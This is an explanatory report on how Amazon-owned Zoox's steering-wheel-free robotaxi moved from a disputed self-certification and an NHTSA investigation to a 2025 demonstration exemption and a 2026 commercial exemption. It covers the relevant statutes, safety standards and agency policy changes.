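# How Zoox's robotaxi went from a 2025 demonstration exemption to a 2026 commercial exemption

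## Why a car without driver controls needs a federal exemption

Zoox, a California company owned by Amazon, builds and operates a robotaxi that carries passengers through city traffic without a human driver. The car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Several US vehicle safety standards still require equipment of that kind, so Zoox cannot lawfully run the car on public roads without an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets and enforces those standards. NHTSA has granted two exemptions. The first, dated August 4, 2025, allowed demonstration rides but no fare revenue. The second, which NHTSA (2026) published on July 31, lets Zoox deploy the car commercially until July 31, 2028.

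The vehicle is small, electric and box-shaped. It seats up to four people facing each other, a layout that *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* (Transport Topics) calls carriage-style. In a letter to NHTSA, Zoox (2022) described the car as bidirectional, with no permanent front or back, and said it steers with all four wheels. Its doors slide sideways, and a horseshoe-shaped airbag protects the riders. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) cover every direction and send data to the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the car.

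Zoox does not sell the car. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox told the agency that it owns the fleet and handles maintenance, routing, customer support and remote guidance itself, so it can quickly fix a safety problem in every vehicle.

### The ban, and who checks

The ban on noncompliant vehicles dates from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act). Now codified at 49 U.S.C. § 30112(a), it prohibits anyone from manufacturing for sale, selling, importing or introducing into interstate commerce a motor vehicle unless the vehicle meets every applicable safety standard and is certified as doing so. The ban also applies to companies that keep their vehicles, because Congress listed introduction into commerce separately from sale. NHTSA has held Zoox's fleet to the standards even though the company never meant to sell it.

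In 2015 Congress added an exception for road testing, but only for manufacturers that had distributed certified vehicles in the United States before the amendment became law that December. These manufacturers can test noncompliant prototypes if they agree not to sell them afterwards. Zoox did not certify its robotaxi until 2022, so the exception does not cover it.

Manufacturers self-certify their vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve new models before they reach the road. The manufacturer attaches a permanent label to each vehicle certifying that it meets every applicable standard. Under the U.S. Code, a company may not issue the certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. It does not have to send the agency any test reports. As Zoox pointed out in its letter, a manufacturer may rely on physical tests,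 computer simulation, engineering analysis or technical judgment. NHTSA applies its own test procedures only after certification.

Self-certification works well enough when everyone agrees on what a standard requires. But when a design is one the drafters never imagined, the manufacturer certifies the car based on its own reading of the rules, and the agency may learn of the disagreement only after the certification label is on the car. That is roughly what happened when Zoox certified its robotaxi in June 2022.

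### What the standards still require

Most Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) cover a single system or hazard. No. 104 covers windshield wipers and washers, No. 111 covers rear visibility, and No. 135 covers the brakes of light vehicles. Congress defined a safety standard as a minimum level of performance, which in principle leaves the design to the manufacturer. But NHTSA wrote most of the standards when every car had a driver, and their wording refers to one.

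NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) removed part of that problem. This final rule revised the crash-protection standards, numbered in the 200s, which had used the driver's seat and steering wheel as reference points for other things in the cabin. A left front seat with no manual controls now counts as a passenger seat, and the manufacturer must protect its occupant as it would someone in the right front seat. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, Nos. 203 and 204, which deal with drivers striking the steering assembly and with the steering column being driven backward, do not apply to a vehicle without steering controls, and No. 207 requires a driver's seat only where there are manual controls. Once the rule was in force, a missing steering wheel was therefore not in itself a violation of the crash-protection standards.

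NHTSA limited the rule to vehicles with forward-facing front seats because it wanted more research on rear-facing and "campfire" layouts. This excluded cabins with facing seats, like Zoox's. Zoox still needed an exemption from some 200-series standards, which make up three of the eight in its later commercial exemption. The rule also did not change the standards on brakes, mirrors, wipers and lamps. NHTSA warned at the time that a vehicle with an automated driving system might still need an exemption.

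Most of the dispute concerned those other standards. In a statement published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Zoox said its discussions with NHTSA concerned mirrors, windshield wipers, a defroster and a foot-activated brake pedal. The robotaxi has brakes, but No. 135 requires a pedal to operate them, and NHTSA's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) gives the missing pedal as an example of a design choice that rules out certification. The steering wheel also came up indirectly in 2022, when NHTSA asked Zoox whether the turn signal cancels when the wheel rotates, a point under the lighting standard.

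Zoox answered that no human can ever drive the car and that its automated driving system (ADS) does not use a windshield or mirrors to see. It also argued that NHTSA was being inconsistent, because if the agency accepted that a driver's seat and at least some manual controls were unnecessary, it could settle the remaining ambiguity by interpreting its own rules. NHTSA maintained that Zoox needed an exemption. Zoox has good grounds for saying that a mirror does not protect anyone if nobody looks into it, but that is a better reason to waive or rewrite a mirror requirement than to certify that a car without mirrors already meets it.

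### Two ways around the ban

Congress gave the Secretary of Transportation, who has delegated the power to NHTSA, two provisions that matter here.

Section 30114(a) lets the agency lift the ban on terms it decides are necessary for "research, investigations, demonstrations, training, competitive racing events ...". In Zoox's case, an exemption under this provision is called a demonstration exemption. Congress did not cap the number of vehicles, set a time limit or require the agency to consult the public.

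Section 30113 is longer and more demanding. NHTSA carries it out through regulations known as Part 555, and an exemption under it is a commercial exemption, because it allows the manufacturer to sell the vehicles or use them for paid service. The agency must publish the application and invite comments. It must then find that an exemption is consistent with the public interest and with the Safety Act, and that at least one of four grounds in the U.S. Code applies:

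- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires.
- It would make it easier to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering that vehicle's safety.
- Compliance would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle whose overall safety is at least equal to that of nonexempt vehicles.

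Zoox applied on the last of these, the equal-safety basis, which compares the "overall" safety of whole vehicles. An applicant can therefore argue that strengths in one part of a design make up for something missing in another, and must supply a detailed analysis showing this. By contrast, a manufacturer claiming a new safety feature has to compare that feature with the standard it replaces. The statute refers to "selling" vehicles, but Zoox keeps its cars. In granting the application, NHTSA read the equal-safety basis as covering vehicles that a company sells or "otherwise commercially" deploys.

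A hardship exemption can last up to three years, but only a manufacturer that built no more than 10,000 vehicles in its most recent production year qualifies. Exemptions based on equal safety, safety features or low emissions can last up to two years and cover no more than 2,500 vehicles sold in the United States in any 12-month period. A company can apply for a renewal. NHTSA must publish its reasons for every exemption it grants, and each exempted vehicle must carry a permanent label listing the standards it is exempt from.

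| | Demonstration exemption | Commercial exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 49 U.S.C. 30114(a) | 49 U.S.C. 30113 and 49 CFR Part 555 |
| Purpose | Research, demonstrations and similar uses | Temporary relief from particular standards, on one of four grounds |
| Who may apply | No restriction in the statute; in practice NHTSA handled only imported vehicles until April 2025 | Manufacturers of US-built or foreign-built vehicles |
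| Public comment | No requirement in the statute | Mandatory before a decision |
| Permitted commerce | Statute silent; no revenue-generating fares under Zoox's exemption | Sale or paid service |
| Duration | No limit in the statute; one year for Zoox | Up to two years on the equal-safety basis, renewable |
| Vehicle cap | No limit in the statute; Zoox's exemption covered only listed vehicles | 2,500 in any 12 months on the equal-safety basis |

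The ban on fares under a demonstration exemption comes from NHTSA rather than from section 30114(a), which does not mention commerce. When NHTSA (2025) invited applications for US-built vehicles, it limited them to "non-commercial purposes". Zoox noted in a footnote to its request that the statute does not expressly prohibit commercial activity, and it cited a January 2025 proposal in which the agency had accepted that some commercial operation might be compatible with a research or demonstration purpose. Zoox still offered to take no fares, and NHTSA (2025) made that a condition in its August permission letter.

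A company that wants to charge passengers therefore has to get an exemption under Part 555, a process that had been slow for vehicles with an ADS. In a June 2025 letter, NHTSA (2025) acknowledged the long processing times and blamed them on a process designed for traditional vehicles and on the difficulty of writing fixed conditions for technology that keeps changing.

### Nuro, the Cruise Origin and what "first" means

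Before Zoox, only one vehicle with an ADS had received a temporary exemption. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) allowed Nuro to deploy the R2X, an electric delivery vehicle with a top speed of 25 mph and no room for people. The decision came about 16 months after the petition. The case was comparatively easy because low-speed vehicles have to meet only one main standard, No. 500, which does not require manual driving controls, and Nuro needed relief from just three of its provisions: mirrors, the windshield, and a limit on how long a backup-camera image may stay on. NHTSA compared the R2X with a nearly identical version that complied with all three provisions and found that the extra equipment would add no safety, since the R2X carries nobody who would need protection or a view of the road. The agency granted the petition on the low-emission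 ground and found that it could also have done so on the equal-safety ground.

General Motors had less success with passenger vehicles. NHTSA's *General Motors, LLC* sought comment on a petition to exempt an electric car without a steering wheel from parts of 16 standards, but GM later withdrew the petition. In 2022 the company petitioned again for the Cruise Origin, a vehicle from its self-driving unit that resembled Zoox's, with campfire seating and no driver controls. NHTSA's *General Motors—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* shows that this request covered parts of only six standards. The revision of the crash-protection rules probably explains some of the drop, though the two vehicles also differed. In July 2024, *GM puts self-driving vehicle without steering wheel on hold* (Shepardson, 2024) reported that Cruise would work on a next-generation Chevrolet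 Bolt instead. According to Quartz, NHTSA had still not ruled on the petition when GM gave up on the Origin.

Nuro received an exemption under section 30113 for a vehicle with an ADS before Zoox did, and planned to use the vehicle for commercial deliveries. News coverage still called Zoox's July 2026 exemption a first. InsideEVs attributed a narrower claim to Zoox, that this was the first exemption for this kind of purpose-built autonomous vehicle to deploy commercially. Unlike Nuro's vehicle, Zoox's carries passengers, so NHTSA could not dismiss the windshield and interior padding requirements on the grounds that no one would be inside.

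### Why Waymo needed no exemption, and what the states decide

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, avoided the exemption procedure by fitting its driving system to conventional cars that kept their steering wheels, pedals and mirrors. NHTSA explained in its 2022 rule that the standards do not prevent a company from deploying an automated driving system in a vehicle with ordinary controls, as long as the vehicle meets all the standards. Zoox did something similar with its test fleet of converted Toyota Highlanders, which it was already running on public roads in three states in 2022.

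In the Nuro decision, NHTSA noted that it had no standard governing how well an automated driving system drives. The agency can act against a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, but a conventional car converted to drive itself needs no federal permission beforehand, regardless of how well its software drives. Zoox, by contrast, had to submit its driving system for the agency's review because its car lacked equipment meant for a human driver.

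A federal exemption does not by itself allow a company to run a taxi service. The federal government regulates vehicle design, while states decide whether a company may operate the vehicle without a driver on their roads and whether it may charge for rides. The August 2025 permission letter required Zoox to comply with state and local law and hold any applicable permits. After NHTSA granted the commercial exemption, Smart Cities Dive reported that Zoox was still working with regulators in Nevada and California to meet their requirements for paid rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco.

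## Zoox certifies its own vehicle and NHTSA investigates, 2022 to 2025

On June 30, 2022, Zoox attached two labels to its robotaxi, one with the vehicle identification number and one certifying that the car met every applicable federal safety standard. The car had not yet driven on a public road. In its announcement soon afterwards, Zoox wrote that it had intended to certify the car "without the need for regulatory changes or requesting exemptions". The Autopian's *Feds To Amazon’s Robotaxi Company* reprints part of the announcement.

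No other developer of a purpose-built robotaxi had certified its own vehicle, according to InsideEVs' *Feds Reviewing Self-Certified Zoox Robotaxi After Public Road Debut*. Cruise had applied for an exemption for the Origin that same year, and a source close to the company told Lee (2022), a Reuters reporter, that Cruise considered applying more responsible. But Lee noted that an exemption usually limits how many vehicles a company can build and for how long. Self-certification would spare Zoox those limits and the wait for a decision, unless NHTSA later concluded that the certification was wrong.

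Zoox described its preparations in the letter it sent NHTSA that November. It chose to classify the robotaxi as a passenger car rather than a multipurpose passenger vehicle, then worked out which requirements in the passenger car standards applied to its design. It had been testing prototypes since 2018. In the eighteen months after it unveiled the vehicle in December 2020, it completed physical tests for every standard it considered applicable. For independent testing, it hired many of the laboratories that NHTSA uses.

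### The Special Order

Zoox had told NHTSA in the spring of 2022 that it was about to certify the car, and had invited agency staff to its offices in Foster City, California. NHTSA formally responded on September 6 with a special order, a demand for information that a company must answer under oath. *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc* warned that an incomplete or untruthful answer could cost Zoox up to $24,423 a day, to a maximum of about $122 million. Anyone who falsified or withheld information could face up to 15 years in prison.

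The order contained 20 requests. A few were routine, such as those for the car's weight and top speed. Many of the others concerned terms whose meaning is clear for an ordinary car. Federal regulations define a driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control system, so NHTSA asked whether the robotaxi had a driver and, if so, who or what it was. Because the car is bidirectional, the agency asked how Zoox had decided which end was the front and when, if ever, the car drove in reverse. Standard No. 101 requires certain hand controls to be within the driver's reach and certain warning lights to be visible to the driver, and NHTSA asked how the robotaxi met those requirements.

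Zoox had certified the vehicle as a passenger car, but it had also posted on Twitter that cars have wipers to keep rain from blocking the view, and that "Zoox isn't a car so it doesn't have that issue." NHTSA quoted the post next to the text of standard No. 104, which requires each vehicle to have a "power-driven windshield wiping system", and asked Zoox for a photograph of the system if there was one.

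In two of the requests, NHTSA stated its own position first. It had written in December 2020 that nobody could certify a car without a brake pedal under Standard No. 135, and it asked how Zoox had done so. It also cited its March 2022 occupant-protection rule, in which it had warned that a car only an automated driving system can operate would probably need either an exemption or changes to other standards, such as those numbered in the 100s. Zoox had already disagreed with the agency's view of the brake pedal in a public comment filed in January 2021.

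### What Zoox argued

Zoox replied on November 7, NHTSA's deadline. The public copy of the letter omits most of its answers on particular standards. Zoox's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2022) told NHTSA that publication would reveal the company's technology and methods of assessing compliance to competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot see how Zoox accounted for the missing pedal or mirrors, but its general legal argument is public.

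Zoox began with the Safety Act, which requires every standard to meet a need for safety. It concluded that what a standard requires must be linked to an identifiable safety need. Zoox conceded that some passages "could be read to require" particular hardware or manual controls. In those cases, it considered the requirement's purpose and origin, why NHTSA had adopted it, and what would meet the need for safety in an autonomous vehicle.

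Zoox then argued that NHTSA had often read its own rules in this way, and cited three letters:

- In 1997 the agency acknowledged that it had not written No. 114 with electronic key cards in mind, and said it would apply the standard to them as best it could.
- In 1999 it considered a hybrid car with start/stop technology that conflicted with the literal text of No. 102. NHTSA decided that the rule prevented only the driver from activating the starter while the car was in gear, and said it would update the wording later.
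- In 2016 it considered a passage in No. 114 that called for the service brake "to be depressed", and accepted that the vehicle could apply the brake by itself, without a driver's foot.

The last of these is the closest to Zoox's case, since it concerns operating a brake by foot. All three are limited as precedents, though, because NHTSA interpreted the standards in a letter each time, whereas Zoox interpreted them itself and certified the car on that basis.

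The remaining support came from a notice on test procedures that NHTSA (2020) had published that December. Most standards set a requirement and describe how NHTSA will test for it. In 2016 the agency had told Google, which was asking about a car with no steering wheel or brake pedal, that a manufacturer could not certify a vehicle unless NHTSA could run its own tests on it. NHTSA withdrew that position in the 2020 notice, saying that the procedures bind only the agency and that a manufacturer may certify a car the agency cannot test in the usual way, as long as the manufacturer acts in good faith and uses reasonable care.

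The notice's example was electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. NHTSA tests it with a machine that turns the steering wheel through an exact pattern, so the agency cannot run the test on a car without one. Under the 2016 letter, a manufacturer could not certify such a car, even if the system worked perfectly. The 2020 notice allowed the manufacturer to rely on a simulation or find another way to steer the car through a test.

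Zoox reported that it had needed this freedom for only a few standards. It assessed 20 of the applicable standards using NHTSA's published procedures as written, and four more with minor adjustments. For another three, it developed its own procedures for applying the controls and left the rest of NHTSA's test unchanged. These figures suggest that Zoox did a good deal of conventional testing, but they cover only the standards that Zoox itself judged applicable. They don't show which individual requirements it set aside before testing.

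### Why NHTSA disagreed

The 2020 notice was less helpful to Zoox than Zoox suggested in its letter. In the notice, NHTSA distinguished between features that matter only because a test uses them and features that the standard itself requires. A manufacturer can leave out the first kind and still certify the car, but a car without a required feature does not comply, however well it performs.

NHTSA used the brake pedal as an example. Section S5.3.1 of Standard No. 135 requires a foot control that activates the service brakes. NHTSA explained that without this requirement, a manufacturer could have certified a car with no pedal, even though the standard's road tests involve pressing one. With it, the manufacturer needs an exemption until NHTSA changes the rule. The same reasoning seems to apply to the wipers, since Standard No. 104 also requires the equipment outright.

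The notice gave Zoox good support for the three tests it had adapted but very little for leaving out equipment. To justify that, Zoox had to rely on the older letters and on its view that a requirement should apply only where it serves its purpose. That view is reasonable as policy but hard to defend as a reading of S5.3.1, because NHTSA had considered a car with no pedal and published its conclusion that nobody could certify one.

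In its June 2025 exemption request, Zoox fairly summarized NHTSA's opposing view that the standards require certain hand and foot controls, and visibility aids such as wipers and mirrors, even on vehicles that only an automated driving system can drive.

### The investigation opens

While NHTSA was studying the reply, Zoox put the car on the road as a free employee shuttle. As part of the launch, the robotaxi carried employees between two company buildings a mile apart in Foster City on February 11, 2023, Shepardson reported for Reuters. Morris (2023) reported in *Amazon's self-driving taxis hit the road in California* that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had granted Zoox a testing permit. To get that permit, Zoox had certified that the car met the federal standards, so the state had accepted the same declaration that NHTSA was questioning.

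On March 3, NHTSA opened an investigation, audit query AQ23001, into the process and technical data behind the certification. *ODI Resume* (2023), the agency's one-page opening summary, lists a population of one vehicle. NHTSA said it would consider how far the certification depended on test procedures that Zoox had developed unilaterally, or on Zoox's own decisions that some standards did not apply to its unusual vehicle. The 2020 notice had left room for such test procedures, so the decisions about which standards applied were probably the greater risk to Zoox.

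Christopher Nalevanko, Zoox's general counsel, said the company remained confident in its certification and that its tests had met or exceeded federal requirements. In a statement that The Autopian reproduced, Zoox called the inquiry an expected next step for the first company to certify a robotaxi of this kind. Zoox also noted that NHTSA had not accused it of a violation, which was accurate in March 2023.

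The investigation was still open in the fall of 2024, when Jesse Levinson, Zoox's co-founder and chief technology officer, announced that the robotaxi would start running in San Francisco and Las Vegas within weeks. The first passengers would be employees. Levinson said the car was "fully FMVSS compliant". Hawkins (2024) reported in *Is Amazon’s robotaxi company trying to sidestep federal safety laws?* that Levinson also said complying had in some cases meant interpreting the rules in a way that made sense for a robotaxi. Michael Brooks, who runs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Hawkins that putting these cars on public roads violated the Safety Act. Brooks thought the law was clear on this and that Zoox was daring NHTSA to enforce it.

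### What the inspectors found

At some point in 2024, three NHTSA employees examined two vehicles at a Zoox facility in Las Vegas, using calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape. In December the agency sent Zoox a report that listed "apparent noncompliances" with eight safety standards.

NHTSA did not publish the report. The Washington Post obtained it through public records requests to state officials in California and Nevada, and The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the Post's account in March 2025 as *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?*. The article names some of the problems but does not list all eight standards. NHTSA (2026) lists eight standards from which Zoox later sought an exemption for its commercial service, including No. 205 on window glass, but these may not be the same eight.

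Most of the problems that the article describes concern equipment for a human driver. The inspectors found no brake pedal, rearview mirrors, windshield wipers or defoggers. Zoox did not deny this, but argued that such equipment makes sense only for a human driver. This was the same legal disagreement as in 2022, although the inspectors had now added measurements.

The inspectors also said that Zoox had not used the required type of glass in the windshields. Zoox could not answer this finding by pointing out that the car has no driver, because bad glass can injure a passenger in a crash whether or not anyone is driving. The company did not mention the glass when it told the newspaper what it was discussing with NHTSA.

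Brooks called the glass "a big screwup" and said it raised the question of what other problems might show up only in crash tests. The inspectors had brought measuring tools, which cannot test how an airbag or a seat performs in a collision. Zoox had told NHTSA in 2022 that its physical tests covered every applicable standard. If the inspectors were right that the windshield was noncompliant, that is a reason to recheck Zoox's claim, but it is not evidence that the car would fail a crash test.

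Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law in New York who studies autonomous vehicles, cautioned that the report's findings did not necessarily make the vehicle unsafe and had no bearing on how well its software handles traffic. Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told the newspaper that Zoox's strategy was to get on the road and ask forgiveness later, hoping to grow faster than regulators could respond. He said the report proved the company was willing to bend the rules.

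Zoox did not hide its design or its intention to certify the vehicle, and it offered NHTSA legal and technical briefings before it was required to explain itself. But it also knew what the agency thought about the pedal, certified the vehicle anyway, and began carrying passengers before the dispute ended.

### The threat of a recall and the California permit

The word "apparent" in the inspection report had a procedural meaning. NHTSA explained in its 2020 notice that it gives a manufacturer the chance to rebut an apparent noncompliance. If the rebuttal fails, NHTSA pursues a recall. Most manufacturers agree to a recall at that point. If one refuses, the agency can send a formal request and then use the statutory process to order the recall.

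The Safety Act requires a vehicle to comply with the standards and separately requires the manufacturer to take reasonable care in certifying it. A company that took reasonable care may escape civil penalties, but it must still stop selling a noncompliant vehicle and fix those already on the road at its own expense. Zoox owned its whole fleet and had no customers to notify, but a recall could still have meant adding mirrors, wipers and a brake pedal to a car that people cannot drive. The alternative was to withdraw the cars or find another legal basis for running them.

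Zoox's permit to test in California was also at risk. To test driverless vehicles there, a company must certify that they meet all federal standards or show that NHTSA has exempted them, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. Zoox had no exemption, so its permit depended on the certification. In a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Wansley found it hard to see how the state could keep allowing the tests without a document from NHTSA excusing the car.

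The California DMV continued to allow them. It said it knew the federal review was still under way and referred other questions to NHTSA and Zoox. Nevada's DMV said it had not taken any action in response to the report. Since NHTSA had made no final finding, neither state had to decide whether the certificate was valid, and Zoox kept operating in both.

### An exemption ends the case

NHTSA said in March 2025 that it was still talking to Zoox and "considering all options". An industry group that represents Zoox had asked the agency in January to reinterpret its rules to allow autonomous vehicles without traditional controls. The new reading would have vindicated Zoox's approach, at least for future cars, but NHTSA told the company that an exemption was the only option.

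Zoox applied for an exemption on June 5. In the request, it maintained that it had certified the cars in good faith under "a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards, and cited its response to the inspection report. It said it was applying "in order to resolve this matter". It expected to keep running its existing robotaxis on public roads while NHTSA considered the request, and expected an exemption to fully resolve the concerns behind the audit query.

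NHTSA granted the exemption on August 4, 2025 and closed its investigation, AQ23001, the same day. By then the investigation covered all 64 purpose-built vehicles Zoox had certified. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the summary that closed the case, the exemption left out certain vehicles from the 2023 model year, which Zoox had taken off public roads. For the rest, NHTSA required Zoox to remove or cover every statement that the vehicle complied with all applicable standards.

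In the closing summary, NHTSA called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying the vehicles when it could have sought an exemption. The summary mentions no recall or fine. NHTSA gave the exemption as its reason for closing the case but still described the inspectors' findings as apparent noncompliances. This outcome fits Koopman's account of the strategy fairly well. Zoox had driven the cars on public roads for about two and a half years before it had federal permission, and it ultimately lost some older vehicles and the compliance labels on the others.

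The legal argument was left undecided, as NHTSA did not rule that the certification was invalid and Zoox did not concede that it was. NHTSA had said in 2020 that a manufacturer would need either an exemption or a change to the standards before it could leave out the brake pedal. In 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed such a change, under which vehicles built only for automated driving would no longer need a brake control worked by hand or foot, as The Next Web reported in *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*.

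## How the demonstration exemption was opened to US-built vehicles in April 2025

Until April 24, 2025, NHTSA granted demonstration exemptions only for imported vehicles, so Zoox's US-built robotaxis did not qualify. The agency began accepting requests for US-built vehicles that day, and Zoox applied six weeks later.

### Why the program served only imports

The wording of section 30114(a) does not limit the exemption to imports. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), a proposed rule from the last week of the Biden administration, traces the restriction to the provision's origins as a refinement of NHTSA's existing practice of exempting some imported vehicles in conjunction with the US Customs Service. The agency then implemented the provision through regulations known as Part 591, which cover only imports. Companies claim the exemption under Box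 7 of the declaration form for importing a vehicle, so people often call it the Box 7 program. A company that builds its cars in California isn't importing them, so it has no reason to file that form.

NHTSA first exempted a vehicle with an ADS this way in 2016. Two years later, as requests increased, it set up the Automated Vehicle Exemption Program (AVEP) within the import program to handle them. From 2016 through 2024, NHTSA exempted 347 imported vehicles with an ADS, for 295 projects in 31 states.

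That is barely more than one vehicle per project, and the process suited the small scale. Many vehicles ran on a fixed route that NHTSA had checked turn by turn, and companies often had to request an amendment just to add a stop. The agency asked follow-up questions about the driving system and the vehicle, then set conditions for each operation in a permission letter.

Those conditions typically ruled out passenger fares and delivery fees. NHTSA worried that a company might claim a research purpose as a pretext. Banning fees meant the agency did not have to separate research motives from commercial ones, which it found hard to do once an operation earned revenue.

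Established manufacturers could test noncompliant US-built prototypes under the exception that Congress added in 2015, but a newer company needed a commercial exemption even to test a few. NHTSA acknowledged in *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) that it had unintentionally given some companies that build vehicles abroad more room to innovate than companies that build them in the United States.

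### Two earlier attempts

NHTSA first tried to close this gap at the end of the first Trump administration. On December 31, 2020, its deputy administrator signed an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency considers public comments. The rule would have created a new Part 589 for US-built vehicles.

*Research and Development Opportunities Expand for US Vehicle and Equipment Manufacturers* (2021), a client alert from the law firm Butzel, describes two tracks for exemptions. A company that already made certified, compliant vehicles would only have had to send NHTSA certain information before putting a noncompliant one on the road. Any other company would have needed the agency's approval. Exemptions would have lasted three years, and companies could not have transferred title to the vehicles or used them commercially beyond the research or demonstration.

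The law firm Foley & Lardner noted that the Federal Register had still not published the rule on January 27, 2021, although Butzel wrote as if it were already in force. By then the new Biden administration had told agencies to withdraw unpublished rules so that its appointees could review them. The rule evidently went no further, because four years later NHTSA was still exempting only imports and described a rule for US-built vehicles as work in progress.

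The Biden administration's proposal of January 15, 2025, known as AV STEP, would have made exemptions under section 30114(a) available to US-built and imported vehicles on equal terms. NHTSA argued that the section does not mention a vehicle's country of origin. It also pointed to section 30114(b), which allows exemptions for replica vehicles in similarly broad language and which the agency already applied to replicas built in the United States and abroad.

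AV STEP was a much larger undertaking than the import program. It would have been voluntary and open to compliant vehicles and to those that needed an exemption. NHTSA proposed two levels of participation, one for vehicles that relied on trained staff to supervise the driving system and step in, and one for vehicles that did not. Each applicant would have needed an independent assessment of its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. NHTSA planned to publish much of each application, its decision letters, and some data from quarterly reports, including the number of vehicles on public roads and the zip codes where they ran.

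The proposal was also more permissive about commercial activity. NHTSA was prepared to allow some under section 30114(a) if the applicant disclosed it and showed that the research or demonstration served a public interest. The agency designed AV STEP for larger operations, for which it found AVEP's detailed, back-and-forth reviews less efficient. It did not intend to replace AVEP, which it considered effective for small numbers of vehicles.

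### The change of April 24, 2025

Three months after Trump returned to office, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a new framework for automated vehicles and linked it to a race with China to innovate. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Automated Vehicle Framework* (2025) sets out its three principles: prioritizing the safety of vehicles already operating on public roads, removing unnecessary regulatory barriers, and enabling commercial deployment. That day, NHTSA trimmed its crash-reporting requirements and opened AVEP to vehicles built in the United States.

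The second step was an open letter from Peter Simshauser, NHTSA's chief counsel. He wrote that the agency would "now begin to accept and process requests" for US-built vehicles used for non-commercial research or demonstration. NHTSA also promised to make the commercial exemption process more efficient, and revised it in June.

Simshauser's letter mostly made a policy argument, that US-built vehicles should have the same opportunities as foreign ones. It cited section 30114(a) without explaining why that section covered them. Four days later, the law firm Crowell & Moring raised practical rather than legal questions in its alert *NHTSA Announces First Actions Under Trump Administration’s New Framework* (2025). It noted that the letter gave no effective date and that the future of AV STEP, which already contemplated the same kind of exemption, was unclear. Simshauser had also promised a Federal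 Register notice "soon". In its notice of July 31, 2026, NHTSA explained that the change covers all types of US-built vehicles and equipment, with or without an ADS, and that the agency reviews domestic and import applications in the same way.

The Department of Transportation described the change as removing a "needless roadblock". The roadblock was real, but NHTSA had already tried to remove it in 2020 and proposed doing so again under Biden. The Trump administration acted without waiting for a rule. Its arrangement was simpler than AV STEP, with no independent assessment or public reporting program, but it kept the ban on commercial use that AV STEP would have relaxed.

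### Whether NHTSA could act without a rule

NHTSA (2025) explained its legal reasoning in the August 2025 letter granting Zoox's request. It repeated that section 30114(a) does not restrict a vehicle's country of origin. It added that its power under that section is "self-executing", meaning that the agency can use it without first issuing regulations. NHTSA concluded that it could decide individual applications while it worked on permanent procedures for US-built vehicles.

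The textual argument is convincing. Section 30114(a) allows exemptions from the entire ban in section 30112(a), which covers manufacture and sale as well as imports. If Congress had wanted to help only importers, it could have allowed exemptions from the import ban alone.

The provision's history offers only weak support for the argument that the exemption covers only imports. Congress moved the provision to its present place in the U.S. Code in 1994, in a reorganization that was not supposed to change the law. If the older version had covered only imports, the move could not have widened it. But NHTSA's account of the history shows only that imports prompted the provision, not that Congress limited it to them.

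If NHTSA could already exempt US-built prototypes under section 30114(a), Congress probably created the 2015 testing exception because it works differently. A manufacturer that meets the exception's conditions can test its vehicles without asking NHTSA, whereas section 30114(a) leaves both the decision and the terms to the agency.

NHTSA also has good support for acting without regulations. Congress required public comment on commercial exemptions and authorized NHTSA to write regulations for exemptions from a separate ban on disabling required safety equipment, but it did neither in section 30114(a). US agencies can also generally choose whether to develop a policy through rules or individual decisions. Part 591 does not prevent this, because it sets procedures for imports and does not address US-built vehicles.

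It is less clear whether acting first was good policy. If NHTSA had begun with a proposed rule, outsiders could have commented on how it should judge these applications, including how large a "demonstration" can be. In the AV STEP proposal, NHTSA had suggested that the stated purpose should be proportionate to the scope of the exemption, because a larger fleet of noncompliant vehicles exposes more people to risk. It had also described AVEP as better suited to small numbers of vehicles. Yet the first US-built vehicles it exempted through AVEP were a fleet that Zoox intended to use for a public ride-hailing service. The public saw the exemption's conditions only after the decision, and parts were redacted.

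NHTSA had been trying to write a rule since 2020. Waiting for it to finish would have kept companies that build cars in the United States at a disadvantage, even though building an exempted car in California instead of abroad does not make it more dangerous. NHTSA also kept the power to modify, suspend or revoke Zoox's permission, so it could correct a mistake without waiting for a rule.

### The end of AV STEP

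According to the law firm Sidley, the government's Spring 2025 regulatory agenda listed NHTSA as still evaluating comments on the proposed AV STEP rule, with no plan to finish or drop it. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026.

Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarizes the agency's reasons. NHTSA had wanted a program that would let it oversee a large share of automated driving, but industry comments suggested that few companies would join. Two industry groups objected to the reporting requirements. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most potential applicants. The ACES Mobility Coalition also objected to new operating restrictions, and saw no meaningful safety benefit from either. Commenters also questioned the independent assessments,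 which NHTSA considered essential to the program, and disagreed about how federal oversight should fit with state and local rules.

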